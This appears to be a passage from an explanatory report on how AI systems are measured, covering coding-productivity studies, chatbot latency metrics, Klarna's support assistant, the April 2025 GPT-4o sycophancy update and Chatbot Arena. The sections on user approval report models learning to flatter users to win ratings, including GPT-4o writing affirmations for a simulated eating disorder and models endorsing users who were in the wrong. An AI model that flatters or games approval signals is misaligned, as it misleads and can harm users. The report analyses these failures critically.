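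The doubling at the company He and colleagues studied includes the effects of other changes there. Their main estimate of AI's effect is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted, give increases of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. But the lower estimates are close to Chen and Stratton's 23%, so the gap between the studies may be much smaller than the gap between their headline numbers.

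Demirer and colleagues found a larger effect partly because they followed individuals who used the tools, while a firm that has adopted agents still employs people who don't use them. Adding agents to autocomplete doubled an individual's commits, from 1.4 to 2.8 times the original level. If non-users alone explained why the rise across a firm was only 20%, about one developer in five would be using agents. That share is possible soon after a purchase but seems low for an average. The type of project probably matters too. Many public repositories are personal projects where no colleague has to approve a change, and the effects were larger for less active developers.

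The age of the code may also explain some of the difference. At the company in He and colleagues' study, adopting AI raised pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. This fits the poor result in METR's first trial, where developers worked on mature projects.

The studies are easier to reconcile on finished work. In Demirer and colleagues' data, releases rose 30% while commits rose 180%, a ratio of one to six. If the same ratio held at Chen and Stratton's firms, a 20% rise in commits would produce about 3% more finished work, which is probably too small an increase to distinguish from zero in their study.

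### Tickets as a measure of finished work

Counting finished issues gets closer to the goal than counting code, but each team decides what counts as an issue. If AI led teams to put more work into each one, the count could stay flat while output grew. Chen and Stratton tested this by training a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and the average predicted length did not change. Issues therefore probably did not get larger, though this does not rule out better work on issues of the same size. Some of METR's participants said the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and testing they added, differed when they could use AI. A count of finished issues does not include added documentation or testing, even if it saves the firm a week of repairs the following year.

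## Response time in language-model services and customer support

A customer who asks about a refund wants a correct answer soon. Latency, the delay between a request and a response, is a popular measure of chatbots because firms can time an answer automatically, while checking whether it is correct is harder. Low latency is partly a goal in itself, since customers dislike waiting. But average latency can hide the waits that users notice most, and a short chat can end with the problem unsolved.

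### From the first token to the last

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole prompt, produces one token, and then generates the rest of the answer step by step. Time to first token (TTFT) runs from the arrival of the request to the first token of output, including any wait for the server to start on it. Time per output token (TPOT) is the average time for each token after that. For an answer of n tokens:

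total time = TTFT + (n − 1) × TPOT

With a TTFT of 0.5 seconds and a TPOT of 20 milliseconds (ms), a 200-token answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

Throughput is the amount of work a server completes per second for all its users. An operator can raise it by serving many users together. In each step the chip has to load the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for thirty users as for one, so serving them together avoids repeating the load. But each extra user makes the step somewhat longer for everyone in the group. The table gives a hypothetical example in which every answer has 200 tokens and prompts take no time to process.

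| Users served together | Time per step | Tokens per second, all users | Time for one answer | Answers per minute | Answers per minute within 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 50 | 4 s | 15 | 15 |
| 32 | 40 ms | 800 | 8 s | 240 | 240 |
| 64 | 60 ms | 1,067 | 12 s | 320 | 0 |

The last column is goodput, the number of requests served within a stated time limit. Going from 32 to 64 users raises throughput by a third but cuts goodput to zero. On a real server, goodput would fall more gradually because answers differ in length. An operator who looked only at throughput would still choose 64 users, the setting at which every request in the table misses the time limit.

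### One slow call in a hundred

Tail latency is the delay of the slowest requests, usually given as a percentile. Suppose 99 calls in 100 take 1 second and the other takes 30. The median is 1 second and the mean is 1.29, and neither suggests a problem to someone who makes a single call. An agent that makes 50 calls one after another has to wait for all of them:

P(at least one slow call) = 1 − 0.99^50 = 0.39

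About 39% of tasks therefore take at least 79 seconds instead of 50. The mean is 64.5 seconds, but no task in this example takes that long. To cut delayed tasks to 1%, the operator would have to reduce slow calls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000.

The formula assumes that slow calls are independent. In practice, they probably cluster when servers are busy, so fewer tasks include a slow call but some include several.

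### Stalls in the middle of an answer

*Etalon* (Agrawal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) argues that the standard measures miss much of what a reader experiences. In one test, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, stopped for 10 seconds in the middle of an answer. This can happen when the server processes another user's long prompt before continuing with everyone else's answers. Such a stall barely raises time per output token (TPOT), which averages the delay over every token in the answer.

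TPOT also doesn't reflect when a stall happens. Suppose a 500-token answer arrives at 20 ms per token, apart from one 10-second stall. TPOT is about 40 ms wherever the stall falls. At an average reading speed, which Agrawal and colleagues put at roughly 6 tokens per second, a reader finishes the first 10 tokens in under 2 seconds. If the stall comes right after those tokens, the reader waits more than 8 seconds for the next word. If it comes after 100 tokens, the reader is still reading them when the answer resumes and may notice nothing.

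Dividing the total response time by the number of tokens in the answer, as some researchers do, can also hide a long wait before the answer starts. In one comparison, almost 60% of requests to vLLM waited more than 25 seconds before the server began work, while no request to a rival program, Sarathi-Serve, waited more than 15 seconds. The two differed by only a few hundred milliseconds on this measure, because a 25-second wait spread over the median answer of 228 tokens adds only about 110 ms per token.

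TTFT includes both that wait and the time to process the prompt, which rises with the square of the prompt's length. A single TTFT limit would therefore be too strict for long documents or too lenient for short questions.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a fluidity index, which borrows from video streaming the idea that a late frame doesn't matter if the player has others in reserve. Each token gets a deadline:

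deadline of token i = target for the first token + i × target gap between tokens

The index is the share of token deadlines met. The target for the first token depends on the length of the prompt. When a token arrives early, the spare time goes into a reserve that later tokens can use. If a token is late even after using the reserve, the evaluator divides the remaining delay by the target gap between tokens, rounds up, and counts that many missed deadlines. The reserve then returns to zero, and the remaining deadlines are measured from the late token's arrival.

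The first two rows of this table are the paper's own example, with a target gap of 100 ms, and the third adds a longer stall. All three leave out the deadline for the first token.

| Gaps before the first ten tokens | Gap before the eleventh | Gaps over 100 ms | Fluidity index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms each | 150 ms | 1 of 11 | 11/11 = 1.00 |
| 100 ms each | 150 ms | 1 of 11 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| 100 ms each | 1,050 ms | 1 of 11 | 10/20 = 0.50 |

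The three answers have the same number of long gaps. The first gets a perfect score on the index because its early tokens built up a reserve of 900 ms. The index penalises the long stall far more than the short one.

The choice of measure changed the results for commercial services too. The chip company Groq delivered 600 tokens per second when measured by time per output token (TPOT), but about a quarter of that when measured by the slowest 1% of gaps between tokens. Providers often advertise the first kind of figure. Groq still had the shortest gaps of the three services tested, but it was the slowest to process prompts. These results are from 2024 and are a poor guide to how the same companies perform today.

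The ranking of vLLM and Sarathi-Serve changed with the metric and the test conditions. Under heavy load, the two were level on time per output token (TPOT), but vLLM looked three times worse on the slowest gaps between tokens. Under a strict limit of 25 ms per token, vLLM looked twice as good as Sarathi-Serve on the slowest gaps. Measured by the fluidity index, both could handle 0.6 requests per second under that limit.

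The index is an improvement, but it depends heavily on the target. Agrawal and colleagues suggest a target of 25 ms per token for chat, or 40 tokens per second, which is more than six times their figure for reading speed. At that setting, the index will penalize stalls that most readers would never notice. They also timed servers without asking users which answers felt smooth. Smooth delivery is also of little use to a program that needs the complete answer before it can act.

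### Waiting for a model to reason

Many current models generate reasoning before they answer, so "first token" can mean the first token of the reasoning or of the answer. Suppose a model starts after 0.5 seconds, writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning at 100 tokens per second and then gives a 200-token answer. The TTFT measured at the server is 0.5 seconds, but the user sees the first word of the answer after 20.5 seconds. A second model with the same TTFT generates only 50 tokens per second but reasons for 400 tokens, so its answer starts after 8.5 seconds. It also finishes sooner, after 12.5 seconds rather than 22.5, despite its worse TPOT.

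Showing users a running summary of the reasoning makes the wait easier to bear, but it also lets a provider report a short time to first token (TTFT) without delivering the answer any sooner. For reasoning models, the times to the first and last tokens of the answer are more informative. The fluidity index would also need adjusting, because it bases the first deadline on prompt length, and a short question can require a lot of reasoning.

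### Scoring accuracy and delay together

A slower model may be the better choice if its extra reasoning corrects the answer. The choice depends on both latency and accuracy, which researchers working on self-driving cars have combined in a single score.

A car's software uses an object detector to draw boxes around the vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights in each camera image. The usual metric is average precision (AP), which summarises precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100 and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one closely enough. Evaluators normally compare the boxes with the image the detector was given, however long the detector took. According to *DaDe* (2022), this leads to detectors that favour accuracy over speed.

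Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, changed what the boxes are compared with:

streaming score at time t = match between the true scene at t and the latest output finished before t

If the detector is still working when a new image arrives, the evaluator uses the detector's previous output. Delay therefore lowers the score through the errors it causes, so nobody has to choose a separate penalty for each millisecond. Li and colleagues tested detectors on city driving videos with 30 images per second.

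| System | Time per image | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector, delay ignored | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| The same detector, streaming | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, streaming | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Intermediate detector, streaming | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, skipping images that will soon be stale | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, also forecasting movement | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| Slower detector with forecasting | 93 ms | 17.8 |

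The accurate detector lost more than four-fifths of its score. It takes 700 ms to process one image, during which 21 more arrive and a car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 metres. The detector's boxes then stay in use until the next set replaces them, when they are about 1.4 seconds old. The fast detector avoided most of this delay but was too inaccurate to benefit, scoring 0.0 on small objects.

The intermediate detector did better than both, and forecasting where each object would be at the time of the comparison helped further. With forecasting, a slower and more accurate detector became the best choice. The best score in a simulation with unlimited graphics processors was 20.3, so more hardware alone would not have closed the gap.

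Fast detectors did poorly at first, but *StreamYOLO* (2022) reports that newer ones, which finish each image before the next arrives, narrow the gap between the two kinds of score. The top two entries in a 2021 streaming competition used such detectors. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) explains that slow detectors lose so much because they skip many images and their results are long out of date.

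A streaming score applies to a detector running on a particular machine, because a faster processor raises the score without any change to the software. The score is also a proxy for safe driving, since a misplaced box around a parked car can lower it as much as one around a child stepping into the road. Li and colleagues note that an evaluator could require a forecast for the moment when the planning software finishes its calculation, which would bring the score closer to measuring what driving requires.

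The formula cannot be applied directly to customer support, because a customer's refund doesn't change while a chatbot writes its reply. A firm could use a simpler measure that counts only answers that are both correct and on time. That would require checking whether the customer's problem was solved, which is the hardest part of judging Klarna's assistant from outside the company.

### Klarna's claims in 2024

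In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced the first month's results of a customer service assistant built on OpenAI's models. According to the announcement, reproduced in FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*, the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before. Klarna said that customer satisfaction was on par with that of human agents and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. ITPro's *Klarna’s AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people* adds the forecast of a $40 million "profit improvement" for 2024.

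All of these figures come from Klarna, which was reportedly considering a stock market listing (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI repeated them, but it supplied the model and had its own reasons to publicise them. The figures may still be accurate, but no independent evaluation of the assistant seems to exist.

The comparison of 2 minutes with 11 is hard to interpret because the assistant and the staff probably answered different questions. Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, later said an AI agent was feasible because customers so often asked simple things, such as whether they had paid. If two-thirds of questions were simple and took staff 6 minutes, while the rest took 21, the average would be 11. An assistant that answered all the simple ones in 2 minutes would then save 4 minutes on each, not 9, and the average over all customers would fall only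 to 8.3 minutes.

The satisfaction claim has the same problem. If staff score 4.5 out of 5 on simple questions and 3.6 on hard ones, they average 4.2 with this mix. An assistant that scored 4.2 on simple questions alone would match their average while scoring lower than they do on the questions it answers.

The figures of 700 agents and 11 minutes are also inconsistent without further assumptions. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, a month's work for some 2,600 people who each handle one chat at a time. The figures are consistent if agents handle nearly four chats at once, or if many of the conversations would never have reached a person. If agents handle several chats at once, the 11 minutes include time spent on other customers, so a drop to 2 minutes is a real gain for the customer but overstates the labour saved.

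The fall in repeat inquiries is the most useful of the claims, because customers with unsolved problems often come back. But the company reported this figure itself, and some customers may have given up instead. A chat that a frustrated customer leaves after 90 seconds also counts as short.

Klarna's $40 million figure was a forecast for all of 2024, made after one month of use. Such a forecast can easily include the savings on staff but omit the customers who might leave because of worse service.

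### Quality, rehiring and the position in 2026

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service and that the result was "lower quality", Finextra reports. Klarna began testing what he called an "Uber-type of setup", in which people log in from home to answer customers. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, he hoped this setup would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna employed through outside firms, and he wanted customers to know they could always reach a person.

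*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) presented this as a reversal. A week later, Siemiatkowski said that such headlines were wrong and that the assistant was getting more work (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Klarna CEO*). The two accounts are compatible because Klarna had never removed all its human agents, as heise online's *After AI offensive* notes, so it could improve the human service while giving the AI more of the simple questions.

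The chief executive's admission of lower quality is more credible than the earlier praise because it was against the company's interest. But it is still only a statement, and he did not say how much quality had fallen or whether the assistant, the outsourced agents or the handover between them was at fault. Neither the interview nor the 2024 announcement proves whether the AI worked.

By November 2025, Klarna claimed that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). In February 2026, Siemiatkowski described a two-tier service, with AI for easy questions and human contact as a "VIP experience". Klarna now recruits some agents from among its own customers. In *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*, Mitchell (2026) quotes him as saying that satisfaction with these agents is "through the roof", but gives no figures. Mitchell also notes that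 Klarna has deleted the 2024 press release. He warns that service suffers when firms base their strategy on cost measures such as deflection, the share of inquiries kept away from human staff.

Klarna's accounts can't answer the question either. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* records a net loss of 1.3 billion Swedish kronor and attributes it to share-based pay and credit losses. Klarna (2026) reports a net loss of $65 million for the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of about $1 billion. At that rate, $40 million is about 1% of a year's revenue, so changes in lending or pay could easily hide both the saving from the assistant and the cost of any customers it drove away.

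### Support agents with an AI assistant

In a study first released in 2023, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,179 customer support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. They could therefore compare agents who already had the assistant with agents still waiting for it, which avoids many of the problems in Klarna's before-and-after comparison. *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that agents with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour.

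Issues resolved per hour is a better measure than the length of a chat, because a chat that solves nothing adds nothing to it. But it can still reward haste:

issues resolved per hour = chats per hour × share of chats resolved

An agent who handles 3 chats an hour and resolves 80% of them resolves 2.4 issues an hour. If the agent rushes and handles 4 chats an hour but resolves only 65%, issues resolved per hour rise to 2.6, while the share of customers left without a solution grows from 20% to 35%. A firm that tracks issues resolved per hour therefore also needs the resolution rate and some measure of how customers feel.

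*Empowering Business Transformation* (2023) reports that customer sentiment improved and fewer agents quit. Among newer and less skilled agents, problem resolution and customer satisfaction rose substantially, so their extra speed doesn't seem to have made service worse for customers. The most skilled and experienced agents gained little.

In a later field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), agents in the lowest-performing fifth followed an AI tool's suggestions 39% of the time, compared with 18% for the top fifth. The best agents may have had less to learn from the tool or been better at recognising poor suggestions.

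These results can't confirm Klarna's claims. In both studies, a person read the AI's suggestions and decided what to do with them, while Klarna's assistant answers customers directly. A 14% rise in output is also much smaller than a cut from 11 minutes to 2. To provide comparable evidence, Klarna could randomly assign customers with the same kind of question to the assistant or to a person, and publish how many in each group had to contact the company again.

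## User approval: the GPT-4o update and Chatbot Arena

Klarna cited customer satisfaction as evidence that its assistant worked. Developers of general-purpose chatbots rely on users' approval even more, because people ask chatbots about everything from tax forms to break-ups, and no single test covers so many goals. Developers use approval to train models as well as to judge them, so a model can learn to win approval in ways that don't help the user.

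### How developers collect approval and train on it

Users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, or pick the better of two answers shown side by side. Developers also run A/B tests, in which they give a small share of users a new version of the model and compare their ratings and usage with those of users who still have the old version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how such feedback can enter training. A model first learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it answers many prompts and receives a score for each answer, based on several reward signals. Training then makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals may reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. When they conflict, their weights determine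 which answer scores highest.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

total reward = w × quality + (1 − w) × approval

With a weight of 0.8 on quality, the honest reply scores 0.74 and the flattering reply 0.66. Lowering that weight to 0.6 reverses the order, with the flattering reply at 0.72 and the honest one at 0.68. Training would then push the model towards flattery in cases like this, even though quality still has the larger weight.

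### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

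By Sunday OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, published on 2 May, said that the update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Neither explanation reports results for a version of the update without the thumbs signal,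 so it is unclear how much of the problem that signal caused.

Before the update's release, OpenAI's evaluations of its behaviour generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

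The A/B test was a weak check because, like training, it measured user approval. Training had rewarded thumbs-up ratings, and the test counted thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on both. An A/B test is much better evidence when it measures something training did not reward. User feedback was still useful, because users objected to the flattery soon after the full release and explained what was wrong, which an average rating cannot show.

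Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI replies in effect that the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. One compromise would be to use thumbs-down ratings to find faulty answers for people to review, without rewarding the model for a thumbs-up. Some users would still press thumbs-down on an honest answer they disliked, but a reviewer could recognise this.

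OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer some updates to volunteers before release. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the A/B results looked good. This last change may be the most important, because the testers' unease was the only warning OpenAI had, and a test for flattery will not catch other unexpected faults.

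### Models' advice compared with people's

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users excessively. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* connects it to training, in which a model may learn to exploit quirks in how people judge answers instead of improving the answers. Early research mostly counted agreement with false statements, such as "Nice is the capital of France." In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied social sycophancy, their term for excessive approval of the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can do this even while disagreeing with the user. If someone admits doing something wrong, it may reply that they did what was right for them.

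The researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and calculated an endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = answers that approve / (answers that approve + answers that disapprove)

| Prompts | People | Models, average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 disputes in which a Reddit forum found the writer in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
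| 6,560 statements about possibly harmful actions | Not measured | 47% |

The paper describes the gap in the first row as 48% more approval, but the figure appears to be in percentage points, because the paper's chart starts at the human rate of 39%. In one of the disputes, described in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), someone had left rubbish on the branches of a tree because the park had no bins. Forum users said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while models responded that the decision was reasonable and the person had done their best.

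The formula leaves out neutral answers and those that only imply approval, which together make up most of the total. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 answers about harmful actions took a clear side, so explicit approval made up about a tenth of all answers (0.47 × 1,432 / 6,560). But Cheng and colleagues also counted the answers in other ways and report that models were still more approving than people.

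The 51% is harder to interpret. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), explains that the models could answer only that the writer was or was not in the wrong. The forum had found every one of these writers in the wrong, so random answers would have scored about 50%. The result shows that models were much more lenient than the forum, but it isn't enough to tell whether the cause was flattery or poor judgement. The requests for advice are better evidence because people and models answered the same questions, but the human answers came from popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, who may be blunter than a friend.

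### What flattering advice does to a conflict

Three randomised experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects of such advice. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done, then wrote a message to the other person. The second experiment also varied whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI system. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o, which had instructions to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

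| Effect of approving replies, compared with disapproving ones | First experiment | Second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

The replies that people rated higher also left them less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. Of those who had read an approving reply, 50% apologised or admitted fault in their message to the other person, compared with 75% of those who had read a disapproving one. In the first experiment and the live conversations, participants who got approval said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. A developer who compared the two kinds of reply by ratings or intended use would pick the approving one.

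Participants also didn't seem to notice the flattery. They called approving and disapproving models objective or fair about equally often. Co-author Cinoo Lee told reporters that making the wording more neutral without changing the content made no difference to the results, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. So OpenAI's testers might have missed the main problem even if the company had acted on their concerns about tone.

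The experiments had no neutral condition. In the live conversations, the disapproving model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "morally unacceptable", which is harsher than most good advisers would be. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral condition would have been hard to create. Without one, however, the experiments cannot separate the two effects.

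Being less willing to apologise is also not always bad. The researchers deliberately asked participants about ambiguous conflicts from their own lives, and nobody checked who was at fault, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The harm is clearer in the first two experiments, where the forum had agreed that the person was in the wrong. All three experiments measured what people said they would do, and none tracked whether they later made up with the other person.

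The researchers tested the models between March and August 2025, so the endorsement rates may no longer hold. When the study came out, Anthropic and OpenAI pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. The study used a version of GPT-4o older than the update OpenAI withdrew, so the problem did not begin with that update, and going back to an earlier version could not have removed it entirely.

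### Posts people engage with and posts they want

Usage is an even more indirect sign of approval than a rating, because people can spend time on something they don't value. Social media companies have long ranked posts by predicted engagement, such as replies, shares and viewing time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such ranking gives people what they say they want.

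In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each participant. The researchers also used Twitter's programming interface to get the ten most recent posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

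Users rated the posts chosen for engagement only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the most recent ones, and they rated political posts chosen for engagement 0.18 standard deviations lower. These political posts were much angrier than those in the chronological feed, and the engagement-ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the other political side. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so by that measure the ranking was a clear success.

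Milli and colleagues then reordered the roughly 20 posts each person had rated, putting the ones the person wanted first. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, mostly because it had fewer posts from the other political side and less criticism of the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want therefore avoids some faults of engagement, but it can still favour posts that confirm what they already believe, much as the participants in the advice experiments preferred replies that took their side.

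The study captured a single moment and used only about 20 posts per person, far fewer than a real platform can choose from. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The exact effects may differ on today's platforms, but the study is good evidence that the posts people spend time on can differ from the posts they say they prefer.

### When users can judge the result

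User approval is good evidence of success when the user can tell at once whether the answer did the job. Someone who asks for a friendlier version of an email can read the result and decide whether it sounds right. For a joke or a birthday poem, the user's enjoyment is most of the goal.

User approval is much weaker evidence when the result comes later, as with medical advice, or when checking an answer takes knowledge the user doesn't have. In the British medical experiment, GPT-4o's users were keener than the control group to recommend language models, although the control group had done better at naming a relevant condition. Approval is also a poor guide when somebody else is harmed, such as the friend who never gets an apology.

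OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction should help when users eventually see the results. If a business plan fails after six months, the user may come to regret the praise. But the plan would not help someone who loses a friend and still blames the friend. For such cases a developer needs another measure, such as whether independent advisers who hear both sides would give the same advice.

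An average rating combines all these requests. A model could become worse at medical questions and better at birthday poems while its average stayed the same. Developers could reduce this problem by reporting approval separately for each kind of request.

### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, ranks models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site started in 2023 and became the standard leaderboard for chatbots, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Hiding the models' names keeps their reputations out of the vote, and the new questions visitors bring every day make it hard for a developer to memorise the answers.

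A simple share of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a rating that best explains all the votes together. On the usual scale, and leaving out ties, the chance that A beats B is:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

| Lead in rating | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
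| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

A model with a 100-point lead would still lose more than one vote in three. Small leads also take many votes to establish. Against evenly matched opponents, a model needs about 1,200 votes to reduce the standard error of its rating to 10 points, and about 120,000 to reduce it to 1 point.

The formula assumes that one number can describe each model's strength, so if model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should usually beat C. This may fail if A is best at code and C is best at poetry. The rating is then an average over whatever visitors happened to ask, which may not resemble what a particular buyer needs.

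Voters can easily judge whether a poem is funny, but many will not check a claim about tax law. They may instead go by how thorough an answer looks, which favours long answers with headings and lists. The Arena introduced a style correction to separate this effect from the rest of the vote:

log-odds that A beats B = difference in strength + b × difference in style

The style term covers features such as length and formatting. The statistical fit estimates b from all the votes. For length, it estimates how much more often an answer wins when it is longer, after accounting for which models wrote the two answers. If A leads B by 100 points and 40 of those points come from its longer answers, the corrected lead is 60 points. A should then win about 59% of votes against B when their answers are equally long.

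Like the length adjustment in HealthBench, this can penalise useful explanation along with padding. It also corrects only for features that software can count, such as headings. Flattery is harder to count, so a model that wins votes by praising users would keep most of that advantage.

### The best of 27 variants

Singh and colleagues found that the Arena let some developers test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the score of the version they chose. They counted 27 private models from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in April 2025, 10 from Google between January and March, and none from academic laboratories.

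This practice inflates ratings even if all the versions are equally good, because of the regressional form of Goodhart's law: the highest rating is probably a lucky one. If each rating has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of several identical versions will overstate its true strength by the following amounts on average:

| Versions tested | Expected overstatement |
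|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, which few users would notice, but it can matter on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

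When the versions differ in quality, some of the gain is real. If their true strengths also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 will score about 28 points above the average version, but only 14 of those points will reflect greater strength. The paper's simulation combined real differences and chance. The size of the simulated gain is uncertain, because the paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

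If the Arena calculated the published rating only from votes cast after the developer chose a version, the part of that version's advantage due to luck would disappear. The rest would remain, including any advantage from pleasing voters without improving the answers. If the 27 versions differ in how much they flatter people, the developer may well choose one of the more flattering ones, and more votes would only confirm that choice.

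Several of the researchers who wrote the study work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies the study criticises. This is a reason to be cautious about the claim that the Arena systematically favoured large companies. Their affiliation doesn't affect the point about choosing the best of several scores, though, because that effect can be shown with arithmetic.

### Llama 4 and training on the Arena's questions

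In April 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had entered on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard turned out to be an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one developers could download. When the Arena later rated the downloadable version, it ranked much lower. The first rating may have accurately measured the experimental model, but developers could learn little from it about the model they could use.

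Developers can also train on the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received about 30% combined. They also trained otherwise similar models on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from 0% to 70% raised the win rate on ArenaHard, a test based on Arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited.

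Some of that improvement is probably useful, because the questions come from real people, and a model that has learned to answer them may serve similar users better. But performance improved little elsewhere, which suggests that a higher Arena rating can reflect practice on the Arena's questions more than general ability. Comparisons are also less fair if some developers have had far more practice than others.

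The Arena's operators disputed parts of the study and defended private testing as a way for developers to find out which version people prefer. Singh and colleagues agree that there are valid reasons for private tests, but they object to hiding the scores that a developer doesn't like. They recommend publishing every result and limiting each developer to about three versions at a time. If the versions were equally good and the error was 10 points, a limit of three in total would cut the expected overstatement from 20 points to about 8. But under a limit of three at a time, a developer could still test three new versions each month, so the limit would do little unless the Arena also published all the scores.

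## Profit as a measure: Zillow Offers and Vending-Bench

A company that distrusts ratings and test scores can judge a system by the money it makes. Profit combines many kinds of error, weighting each by what it costs the business. In the fraud example, somebody had to decide that a missed fraud costs $500 and a false alarm $10, but a bank's accounts would already include both costs. Profit is also hard to fake for long, because a business that keeps losing money eventually can't pay its suppliers or rent.

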